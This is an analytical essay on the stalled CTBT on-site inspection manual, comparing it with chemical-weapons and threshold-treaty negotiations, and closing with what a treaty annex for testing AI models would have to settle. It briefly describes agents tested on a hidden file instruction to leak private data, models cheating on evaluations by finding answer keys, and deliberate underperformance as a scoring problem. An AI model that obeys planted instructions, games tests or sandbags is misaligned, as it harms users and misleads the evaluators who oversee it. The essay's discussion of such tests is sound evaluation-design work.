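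Russia has continued to take part in the technical work since revoking its ratification. It is still a signatory, and it completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities in December 2023, shortly after the revocation. Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, said in Chernenko's interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that Russia was still operating its stations and sending their data to Vienna. He also confirmed that Russian experts were taking part in the Namibia exercise.

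In late 2025 the threats extended to testing itself. President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests and said he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first. AP reports that in April 2026 Floyd warned that one country's test could start a spiral that might never stop. He had recently made his case to the Russian foreign minister in Moscow, and he wanted China, Russia and the United States to find a way to ratify the treaty together. In August he wrote in *Less testing was a choice* that some governments were speaking about testing more openly than they had in years.

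Inspections are meant for accusations of this kind. Floyd told Chernenko that the monitoring network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. The network is twice as sensitive as its designers planned. The treaty also bans smaller nuclear explosions, and Floyd said the network would never be able to register those with a yield close to zero. For those, he said, states would have to rely on consultation, confidence-building measures and, in the end, an inspection.

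This would revive the quarrels of 1995 and 2009 over intelligence data, because if the network has recorded little or nothing, a request for an inspection has to rest mostly on a state's own intelligence. Coxhead and Jepsen offer the reassurance that several stations would usually have detected the event anyway, but that applies much less to a very small explosion. China denies the American accusations, but because the treaty is not in force, it could not invite a treaty inspection to refute them even if it wanted to.

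The politics may well make delegations less willing to compromise on access. AP also mentions a war against Iran, which Trump said was necessary to keep Tehran from getting a nuclear weapon. The American and Iranian delegations were on opposite sides of most of the disputes in 2009, and it is hard to imagine either trusting the other's wording more now. Technical cooperation continued, though. When the secretariat tested geophysical methods at a cave in Slovakia in late 2025, China helped it try distributed acoustic sensing, which uses a fibre-optic cable as a long row of vibration sensors.

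The tests in Slovakia also included active seismic surveys, one of the methods Britain had found missing from Coxhead's plan in 2009. The secretariat had already tried them at a mountain site in Austria in 2022. The equipment and practice for these surveys have advanced, though the corresponding chapter of the manual may not have.

Money became tighter as well. The Commission's 2026 budget is $139.3 million at its own exchange rate, the same as in 2025, with no increase for inflation. States were also slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84 percent of the year's contributions, down from about 94 percent a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. If the contributions due were about as large as the budget, the drop comes to roughly $15 million.

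The effect on the manual is hard to judge. Drafting costs little compared with monitoring stations, although governments pay for flights and experts' time. Exercises cost far more, and the secretariat relied partly on gifts for the one in Namibia. Canada supplied two radiation imagers, paid for a specialist in information management and helped with the cost of shipping equipment. The Commission's members gave up $12.4 million of its surplus from 2022 and 2023, of which $9.9 million went to keeping the monitoring network running and $2.3 million to building expertise in member states. At the end of 2025, the inspection division had 33 of the secretariat's 325 staff, or 10 percent, up from about 7 percent when it opened in 1997.

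### Namibia, October and November 2026

The organisation scheduled the third Integrated Field Exercise for six weeks in October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Africanews, reporting from the desert during the exercise, said it would end on 20 November. It was the organisation's first large exercise in Africa. Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part.

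An international group of experts wrote the scenario and placed physical clues in the landscape, without using nuclear material. One group played the inspectors and another the inspected state. Others represented the states that had requested the inspection. Their role matters for the manual because its drafters have to settle how much a requesting state's observer may see. Floyd's reason for rehearsing in the field was that nobody can foresee everything when planning on paper.

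He also said that in a real inspection, an international team would carry out agreed checks, using technologies and procedures approved in advance. That fairly describes what the treaty intends, but in Namibia the team used procedures that the secretariat had fixed in advance and that states still have to approve.

The exercise could still be useful to the drafters. In 2009 the arguments over analysis time and departure each relied on a single measurement from Kazakhstan, and the exercise in Namibia can provide a second measurement of each. If the team leaves much faster than in 2008, that would support Iran's demand for a 72-hour limit. If it again needs about six days, the limit will look unrealistic for a full-scale inspection.

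The secretariat prepared for the evaluation during 2025, using what it had learned in Hungary, and has a database for the evaluators' observations. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a review of the exercise and a multi-year plan to have inspections ready by the time the treaty enters into force. The secretariat then has to pass the lessons to the delegations before they can change the manual. After the exercise in Kazakhstan, Coxhead took about 11 months to bring his seven papers to Working Group B. At the same pace, proposals based on the Namibia exercise would reach the group in the second half of 2027.

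## Why the manual stalled: the explanations compared

Nobody can adopt the manual before the treaty enters into force, but delegations could have agreed on its text years ago. There are at least five possible reasons why they haven't.

The simplest explanation is that nobody has to finish the manual. No one knows when the treaty will take effect, so a delegation that dislikes a paragraph loses nothing by waiting another six months. If this is the main reason, the manuals for the monitoring stations should be stalling too, and negotiators with a deadline should finish even sensitive texts.

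Consensus could also explain why the manual stalled. Every signatory may attend, and one objection is enough to keep disputed text in brackets. If this explanation is right, any large body that works by consensus should stall, with or without a deadline, while two governments negotiating alone should be able to finish.

Another explanation is that governments worried about what inspectors might see. A government with secrets in the search area has good reason to fight over helicopters, cameras and software. If this explanation is right, we would expect delegations to finish the harmless passages and stall on the intrusive ones, even when the same forum negotiates both.

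The United States stayed away from the inspection work from 2001 until about 2009. If its absence caused the delay, the drafting should have slowed in those years and recovered afterwards.

The explanation kindest to the drafters is that they were still learning. Nobody had carried out a real inspection under this treaty, so early rules might well have been wrong. If so, we would expect the text to stay open wherever methods are changing, and delegations to settle it soon after a good test.

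Three other sets of negotiations help to tell these explanations apart, because each predicts something different about them:

| Explanation | Monitoring manuals (same forum, less intrusive) | Chemical weapons commission (consensus, with a date ahead) | Threshold treaty protocol (two parties, very intrusive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Unfinished | Finished | Unfinished, unless something else forces a decision |
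| Consensus among many states | Unfinished | Unfinished | Finished |
| Security stakes | Finished | Finished, except for the intrusive parts | Unfinished |
| American absence | Finished, since the Americans stayed | Finished | Finished |
| Technical learning | Unfinished while equipment changes | Finished where experts had experience | Finished after a test |

### The manuals for the monitoring stations

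Working Group B also drafts the manuals for the monitoring stations, with the same delegations, the same habit of consensus and no deadline. These manuals carry legal weight, because the Protocol obliges the stations to meet the requirements in them. But the stations are much less intrusive than an on-site inspection, since a government that hosts a seismic station knows where it is and what it records.

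Drafting started quickly. The first draft of the infrasound manual, dated 12 August 1998 (UN, 1998), had 40 pages. By 16 February 2000 it had reached its eighth revision and shrunk to 37 pages (UN, 2000). The seismic manual reached its eighth revision the same day, with 41 pages in the UN entry. It had gone through seven revisions in about 17 months, but the next two took four and a half years.

This slowdown has two plausible causes. The text may have been nearly finished, although the seismic manual still grew by 11 pages before September 2004. Alternatively, the drafters may have lost urgency after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Contributions to the inspection manual also became much smaller in the spring of 2000, which is consistent with both manuals slowing for the same reason. That reason cannot be the Americans' absence, because they were still taking part in all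 of the work then.

The manuals for the International Monitoring System (IMS) are still drafts. *Enhancing Operational Excellence* (Agrebi, 2025) describes how the secretariat revised its training for station operators, partly so that operators comply with the "draft IMS Operational Manual". The latest publicly known revision of the seismic manual is the tenth, from 2004. It is therefore unclear whether delegations have agreed on the text and are only waiting for the Conference, or still disagree about it.

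The stations operate anyway. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 stations, meaning they met all the technical specifications and performance criteria. Eight more were complete but not yet certified, and work on 13 had not started. *Advancements in Quality Assurance for the Comprehensive Nuclear-test-ban Treaty International Monitoring System* explains that the draft manuals for the seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic stations set out how to establish and maintain a station and verify its performance. So operators follow these drafts in their daily work, even though no Conference has approved them.

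The secretariat can also make arrangements with each host government separately. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement covering matters such as customs duties and the Commission's legal immunities, and 42 of these are in force, including Indonesia's, which took effect in 2025. The secretariat cannot do this for inspections, because nobody knows in advance which state will be inspected, and that state may regard the inspectors as hostile.

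Running a station also reveals bad rules fairly soon, because data go missing or an instrument fails its calibration. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's initial plan for the data centre, from 1997, allowed for this by providing for updates as the work progressed. Inspectors have had two full-scale exercises before the one in Namibia, while the monitoring staff have had decades of daily practice.

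The comparison with the monitoring manuals suggests that technical learning alone doesn't explain the stall. Monitoring equipment also keeps changing. In 2025 alone, the secretariat installed five new-generation systems for detecting radioactive gases. Such changes may be a reason to keep revising the manuals, but they haven't stopped anyone from using them. The comparison is less useful for judging the roles of deadlines and consensus, because the monitoring manuals would still be drafts today even if every delegation had agreed on the full text.

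### The chemical weapons commission, 1993–1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, is a better test of what a deadline can do. It was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, so no single government could hold it up. A preparatory commission of 162 states met in The Hague to plan for the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The commission took all its decisions by consensus, according to its *Final Report* (1997).

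For most of its life, this commission had only an expected date for the convention's entry into force. Its programme for 1994 allowed for the final 180-day wait to begin on 16 July, which would have put that date in January 1995. But ratifications came more slowly. According to an OPCW record, Hungary's ratification, the 65th, arrived on 31 October 1996 and fixed the date at 29 April 1997.

The commission finished a good deal of work while it still expected an early start. In April 1994 it adopted four sets of guidelines for inspecting plants that destroy chemical weapons. By the end of that year it also had a procedure for checking the inspectors' equipment on arrival. The test-ban secretariat was still collecting advice on that subject in 2022.

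Some of the chemical weapons commission's solutions dealt with worries that delegations raised again in Vienna in 2009. When the commission approved a draft safety policy for inspectors, it added that safety rules do not release a state from its duty to give access. Its working group on verification noted a rule that instruments must let the inspected state see what information they have collected. The rule explicitly gave the state no right to prevent the collection, except where the convention or the organisation's regulations already allowed it. The group expected some uses of infrared instruments to require software that reports only whether a chemical is present. The problem Russia raised in Vienna, that one instrument can have several functions, needs a similar remedy.

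The rest of the commission's record is less impressive. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, count 23 draft agreements, provisions and guidelines that the founding resolution had asked for, of which the commission completed 10. The commission also identified 46 further issues, from the declaration of old weapons to the treatment of castor bean plants, and the Conference settled only two of these at its first session. Kenyon had headed the commission's secretariat, so he had an interest in presenting its work favourably, but these figures are unflattering.

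The unfinished texts included guidelines for inspecting former weapons factories, the list of approved equipment, and rules for protecting samples sent to outside laboratories. The commission also failed to complete guidelines for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons. An OPCW index of the commission's papers records no final approval of a guideline on sampling in these investigations.

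Guidelines for challenge inspections also remained open. In a challenge inspection, a party that suspects another of a violation has inspectors sent there at short notice. This is the closest equivalent to an on-site inspection under the test ban, which has no routine inspections. The commission could not agree on the guidelines even though the subject had its own expert group and four years, and the convention came into force more than two years after the earliest possible date.

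The commission completed guidelines for visits that governments expected, at sites they had declared themselves, but left the procedures for surprise visits open. This weakens the view that a deadline would have finished the test-ban manual. Security stakes explain much of this pattern, but not all of it. Inspectors can also learn secrets at a destruction plant, and the quarrels over old chemical weapons were partly about who would pay.

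The OPCW still began work. The commission's secretariat had started training 148 future inspectors in January 1997. States sent in their first declarations in May, and inspections began in June, with about 60 issues unresolved. OPCW's *Procedure for Addressing Unresolved Issues During the First Intersessional Period* (1997) called for "every effort" to resolve them, because they affected immediate implementation. The Executive Council took over the task in mid-1999.

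Feakes and Kenyon show how far the work had come by 2000, three years after entry into force:

| Origin of the issues | Number | Settled by formal decision | Settled in practice | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding resolution, including organisational tasks | 36 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| The commission's own list | 46 | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| Raised after entry into force | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

They warn against treating the individual figures as exact, but about a third of the 82 issues inherited from the preparatory years were still open after three years of inspections. For most of the issues described as "settled in practice", the OPCW's secretariat had adopted its own approach and states had gone along with it. The test-ban secretariat fills gaps in its draft manual in much the same way, but the OPCW's inspectors worked in states that had already accepted a binding treaty.

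According to Feakes and Kenyon, practical experience made it fairly easy to resolve some issues that the commission had debated for years, while others turned out not to need an answer. This supports the view that early agreement can be unwise, but states and inspectors learned these things by carrying out inspections. A delegation that waits in Vienna for the treaty to take effect learns much less.

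The American role was also different. The United States did not submit its declaration on chemical industry sites during the first three years, and other states responded by arguing over how to select industrial sites for inspection. Feakes and Kenyon think several of the new issues would probably not have arisen without this delay. So a major power that takes part in the talks can still cause disputes by not meeting its own obligations.

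### The threshold treaty, 1974–1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1974 to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The United States later doubted that it could verify the limit and held back ratification. In November 1987 the two sides opened talks on nuclear testing, which led to a new verification protocol.

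The United States and the Soviet Union tried out the methods before agreeing on the text. In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion was. The two governments signed the new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

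Placing foreign instruments close to a live nuclear device is a more serious security problem than most of what a test-ban inspector would do. The two governments still agreed to it in about two and a half years, so high stakes alone do not make agreement impossible. Both expected to host visits as well as make them, and both could prepare because the visits were for announced tests at known sites.

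The two governments had a reason to finish even without a deadline. The American objection to ratifying was about verification, so a better protocol removed the obstacle. Completing the manual in Vienna would not automatically bring in any of the missing ratifications, although it might help with a government that wants to see the procedures first.

The 1988 experiment also supports the idea that tests help drafters. But the two governments that had to accept the result had designed the test together and taken the risks themselves. In the 2008 Kazakhstan exercise, the people playing the inspected state had no real secrets to protect, so the exercise could not show a suspicious government what it would lose by being inspected.

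This is the weakest of the three comparisons. The protocol differed from the manual in the number of parties, the kind of visit and the political climate, since relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly. No one can say how much each difference contributed.

### Why nobody forces a vote

The Commission can approve a disputed paragraph by a two-thirds vote. If all 187 states that had signed the treaty by the end of 2025 voted, 125 could approve the paragraph and 63 could block it. Iran was almost alone on several points in 2009, so its opponents might have won a vote on them. No vote on the text of a verification manual has come to light, but one could have gone unreported because many of the Commission's papers are not public.

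The delegates brought their habits from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. There, a participant recalls in an interview published by ADST (2016), an American oral-history project, you either "sat silently and let the gavel fall" or spoke up and denied consensus. Under this practice, a delegate can object in one sentence, but calling for a vote is much harder because the majority has to be willing to defeat another government openly.

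The majority would also gain very little, because the Conference would still have to adopt the text later. The outvoted government might be one of the nine whose ratification is missing. Outvoting Iran on departure times, for example, would give it another reason not to ratify, and nobody could use the resulting paragraph until it did.

The treaty itself is the best example of what such a victory achieves. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva in 1996, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008, *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). This got the treaty past India's veto, and 71 states signed on the first day. But India is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and it still has not signed.

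If the treaty entered into force, inspectors might arrive in a country that had lost the vote on their access rights. They would need visas, an escort to the inspection area and officials willing to let them work. The inspected state would make the first judgement about what its own security requires. It could follow every paragraph it disliked as slowly and narrowly as possible, which would be harder to justify if it had accepted the wording.

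That argument has limits. A state that ratifies is bound by the treaty's inspection rules whether or not it liked the drafting, and a team leader is better off with one clear paragraph than with two bracketed ones. A vote could help with report formats or the time allowed for analysing data, where little depends on the host's goodwill, but it would help much less with access to a military base.

Each of the large powers also prefers consensus because voting could cost it a passage it cares about. The United States might outvote Iran on intelligence data, but it could then lose to a coalition that wants tighter limits on inspectors. Such a coalition could draw on the G77, which has more than 130 members, although not all of them have signed the treaty and they do not agree on everything. Russia would not want others to outvote it on source code.

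### Which explanations hold up

The lack of a deadline is still a large part of the explanation, but the phrase is a little misleading, because the chemical weapons commission also had no fixed date until its last six months. It did have a treaty that everyone expected to take effect soon, followed by inspections that would show which disputes mattered. The drafters in Vienna lost both when the prospect of entry into force receded, and announcing a date for finishing the manual would not restore them.

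Security stakes explain which passages stalled. The chemical weapons commission completed its procedures for expected visits but not those for challenge inspections. In Vienna, the disputes recorded in the leaked CTBTO cable of 2009 were largely about what inspectors may do or see and who decides. The threshold treaty shows that two governments can overcome this problem when both want the treaty and both will be inspected, but not that nearly 190 can.

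Requiring consensus probably makes each disputed passage harder to resolve, because every holdout has to be satisfied. But 162 states completed a working set of inspection procedures under the same rule, so the rule alone can't explain the stall. It does the most harm when holdouts have no obligation to settle.

The American absence is the weakest explanation because it does not fit the timing of the delay. The clean model text, the largest step towards a usable manual, appeared in February 2008, while the Americans were away. After they returned, they raised objections of their own, and the August 2009 session ended with many passages in brackets or postponed. Their absence did deprive the work of money and expertise, and may have left some technical chapters weaker.

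Technical learning explains some of the later revisions, such as those on cameras and gas sampling, where early specifications became outdated. It explains few of the 2009 disputes, because better measurements could not have settled most of them.

These three cases give fairly good evidence that neither consensus nor security stakes alone is enough to stall a manual. They can't show how many years each factor added. The chemical weapons commission had some 20 expert groups on verification, an expected start date and declared sites to inspect, all at once. Separating the effects of these would require a body with a fixed deadline and only surprise inspections to prepare for, and none of the three was like that. Political relations also changed, and the consensus and security explanations may be linked, since a government with secrets to protect has more reason to use consensus to delay.

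### Does the delay do any harm?

Some would say that the manual's delay doesn't matter much yet, because nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force and the secretariat can train its teams with a frozen draft. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites an American scientific study which concluded that an on-site inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tonnes of TNT equivalent. If the inspectors can already do that, a finished manual adds little for now. A text completed in 2000 would also have needed extensive revision, and the OPCW was able to function even though it began work with about 60 open issues.

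The usual reply is legal. Article IV requires the verification system to be able to do its job when the treaty enters into force. Aust and colleagues conclude that the inspection procedures must be in place by then, and add that the Conference must also approve the manuals for the monitoring technologies and the data centre. This argument is weaker than it appears because, as FAS's *Article IV* points out, the treaty never quantifies its verification requirements, beyond indicating that the monitoring system and data centre must be operational. A government could claim that a well-trained team with a good draft satisfies the article.

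The practical reply is stronger. The OPCW could start with routine visits to declared sites and correct its mistakes as it went. It didn't immediately need its missing guidelines for challenge inspections, and Coxhead and Jepsen observed in 2009 that states had made little use of "anywhere-anytime" inspections under any treaty. The test-ban organisation would have no routine visits to practise on. Its first inspection would follow an accusation of a secret nuclear test, and fieldwork would have to start within nine days of the request. If the team and its hosts then disagreed about seismic stations or software, they would have to settle it while the evidence faded.

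The unfinished draft may also be reducing support for the treaty, although this is harder to show. An official in a government that has not ratified cannot say exactly what inspectors could photograph or take home, and someone who opposes the treaty can assume the worst. For most of the states that have not ratified, nuclear strategy and relations with rivals surely matter more than the manual, but a clear text would remove one excuse for staying out.

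Inspection procedures could be useful even before the treaty enters into force. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed signatories could invite visits to their test sites to build confidence in their moratoriums. After the US accusations against Russia and China in 2025, a government offering such a visit would have to decide what visitors may measure and what it may hide. It could save time by borrowing procedures that the treaty's signatories had already accepted.

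As drafting drags on, the group also loses experience that exercises cannot replace. France and China carried out their last nuclear tests in 1996, and the other three recognised nuclear powers had stopped by 1992. An engineer who was 35 at one of the 1996 tests is 65 now. Fewer and fewer drafters have seen what an underground nuclear explosion does to the ground above it, and those who have would be the best judges of whether a paragraph in the manual makes sense.

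## 2023–2026: what an AI testing annex would have to settle

The drafters in Vienna had a signed treaty to write for, but no treaty with a binding annex on testing AI models appears to be in force. Under the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, parties are to require testing where appropriate, but the convention has no annex on how to do it.

The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have only begun to talk. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, but they did not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater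 Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names. The next exchange was due "by November" in one text and "in November" in the other. In a rolling text, negotiators would have to bracket each of these harmless differences.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful, but it wouldn't oblige either country to adopt the other's practices.

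Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

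Even the incident channel needs a definition of what should trigger a warning, and experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that breaks into a website without causing harm would meet Triolo's criterion but not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents.

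### Draft agreements that leave testing for later

Private researchers have gone further than governments and drafted whole treaties. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to everyone's survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of such systems.

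The draft limits the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side may refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

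Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Computation is easier to define. For example, chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and the draft deals with this in one sentence by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total. A rule for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would take many pages.

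The draft still calls for some testing. A technical body may pause a monitored training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft leaves it to an annex to settle how the body would monitor these runs, among other matters. Scher and colleagues also want the body to evaluate models trained between the two limits, so that it can adjust the limits as training methods improve.

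Proponents of annexes cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country worked out the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a better precedent than the test ban in one respect, because only two parties had to accept each text. But the agency inspects facilities it knows about in advance, and each country can negotiate over its own, while a common standard for testing models has to suit every country at once.

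The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Two governments can probably agree faster than the nearly 190 signatories in Vienna. But if either opposed a stricter limit, the limit would lapse after 30 days, and a developer could postpone its training run until then.

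*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, left even more open. The parties would negotiate in good faith to create an organisation that would enforce the treaty and update its thresholds. When the test-ban negotiators postponed the inspection procedures, their governments set up a body that same year to write them. The 2023 draft would postpone creating such a body as well.

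### What the institutes had to agree on

Government institutes have done the most practical work on common tests. Ten of them, none from China, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

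The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first exercise in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The network published the results of this third exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

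*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the third exercise, shows how many choices such a test involves. Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on each risk, mostly taken from seven public collections. Some came from chatbot tests and needed rewriting, so that a question such as "how can I do this" became an instruction to do it.

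The agents used tools that only simulated actions such as sending money or reading a file. This prevented real damage but made the test less realistic. Some of the original collections used a language model to simulate the tools, but its output changed from run to run, so the organisers replaced it with fixed code. They then translated everything into eight languages. The tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the participants had to discuss which parts of the tools' code to adapt.

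They also had to define success. When a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent passed only if it refused. When the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to send away private data, the agent failed if it either followed that instruction or refused the user's request. When the request was vague or unexpectedly risky, an agent that couldn't operate its tools failed.

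A treaty that limits dangerous capabilities would have to score that last case differently, because a model that can't operate its tools is also less able to do harm. The same recording could count against a model in a safety test and in its favour in a treaty test, so the drafters could not copy the institutes' scoring rules into an annex unchanged.

Two other AI models judged the agents' work alongside human annotators. The developer of one judge said the model supported only English, although most of the runs were in other languages. Seah and colleagues measured how often the judges and the humans disagreed, but the humans could consult the judges' verdicts, which may have made disagreement look rarer than it was. The main measure also recorded a disagreement only when one side chose "pass" and the other "fail". If a human thought an agent had completed part of a fraud and the judge thought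 it had completed all of it, this counted as agreement, even though that difference could determine whether a treaty permitted or banned the model.

The institutes shared a method, but some differences in their testing remained. France and South Korea ran their own variations. The report also has separate analyses of changes to the prompts in the cyber tests and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked. Such a bug can lower a score even if the model has not changed. The institutes said they were mainly interested in the method, not in the models' results.

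In December 2025 members of the network met in San Diego and reached what the US standards agency NIST (2026) calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, what settings to run a model under, how to score results, and how to get a model's best performance.

Ten members got from a first trial to common guidance in less than two years, which looks very fast compared with the inspection manual. But the guidance isn't binding, and no country has to stop a project because of a test score. The country most likely to disagree with the Americans about a treaty test isn't a member. The experts in Vienna also made good progress in 1997, when they were still only exchanging papers.

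### Settings that can decide the verdict

No published agreement contains a full testing annex. The institutes' guidance, the draft treaties and the test results published so far suggest that one would have to settle at least these points:

| Subject | What the annex would have to fix | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The attempts, computing time and expert effort evaluators may use to draw out a model's best performance | With too little effort, a capable model looks weak |
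| Tools | The test harness, meaning the software and settings through which the model runs | Better tools can turn failures into successes |
| Model access | Whether evaluators get the public version, an internal one or the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | The public version may lack abilities that the internal one has |
| Safeguards | Whether filters and trained refusals stay on | A refusal can hide an ability |
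| Scoring | What counts as success, who judges it and how to treat cheating | The same run can count as a success or a failure |
| Deliberate underperformance | How evaluators check whether a model is doing worse than it can | A low score may mean nothing |
| Secrecy of weights | Where the test takes place and who may copy the model | Tight restrictions may rule out the best tests |
| Dangerous results | Who may see a successful attack or a recipe for a weapon | Other governments may be unable to check the verdict |

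In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. That makes sense for a ranking, but for a treaty, what the model can do when well equipped would matter more. If a treaty set a limit of 80 percent, the choice of harness would decide whether Astra complied.

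The second result depends on how runs are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete in half its attempts. In June 2026 it reported 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as failures must give a lower figure than counting them as successes, and the middle figure presumably leaves them out. METR does not consider the estimates robust, and its tasks are too short to measure the longer times reliably.

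Longer tasks would give METR better estimates, but they couldn't establish how cheating should be scored. A model that finds the answer key to a programming test has shown that it can find something its developers did not want it to find, but not that it can program. A treaty on automated research might reasonably count this as a failure, while one on cyberattacks might count it as a success.

### A worked example

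Suppose a treaty bans the release of any model that can carry out more than 50 of 100 test cyberattacks. An invented model succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts at 20 easy tasks and in 20 percent of its attempts at 40 harder ones. It never succeeds at the other 40. The attempts are independent, and a task counts as solved if one attempt works. The expected results are:

| Test setting | Tasks solved | Verdict |
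|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 26 | Allowed |
| Five attempts | 47 | Allowed |
| Five attempts, with tools that raise success on the harder tasks to 30 percent | 53 | Banned |
| Ten attempts | 56 | Banned |
| Ten attempts, with safeguards that block half of each group of tasks | 28 | Allowed |
| Ten attempts, after removing eight tasks solved only by cheating | 48 | Allowed |

With ten attempts, the model's chance of failing a harder task every time is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. It therefore solves about 36 of the 40 harder tasks and practically all of the easy ones.

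Every row of the table is defensible. A single attempt is realistic if the first failure would expose the attacker, and ten are realistic if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Testing with safeguards makes sense for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but much less for one whose weights someone might steal. Governments have to decide which attacker they are worried about before choosing a row, and they cannot make that decision by measurement.

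Fixed settings would still leave some uncertainty. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of possible attacks and the model solves about half, the usual margin of error is roughly 10 tasks in either direction. Using four times as many tasks would halve the margin as a percentage. The annex would also have to specify what happens when a model solves 47 or 53 tasks.

### The inspection disputes in a new form

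Neither the institutes nor the draft agreements compare these choices with the disputes in Vienna, so the parallels are inferences, though some are close. In 2009 the secretariat wanted seismic stations 3 to 5 kilometres apart, while the Americans wanted to let the team leader choose the distance. Setting an elicitation budget also means deciding how hard to look. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of its attempts, there is about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success in ten attempts, a 63 percent chance in 100, and a 95 percent chance in 300.

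A fixed minimum number of attempts would stop a government from allowing ten and then declaring its company's model harmless. A fixed maximum would protect a developer from evaluators who keep trying until something works. Evaluators would dislike both limits if they had found one suspicious ability and wanted to spend most of their time on it. The test ban treaty's inspection area has boundaries, so about 40 stations can cover it, but no number of prompts can cover everything a user might type.

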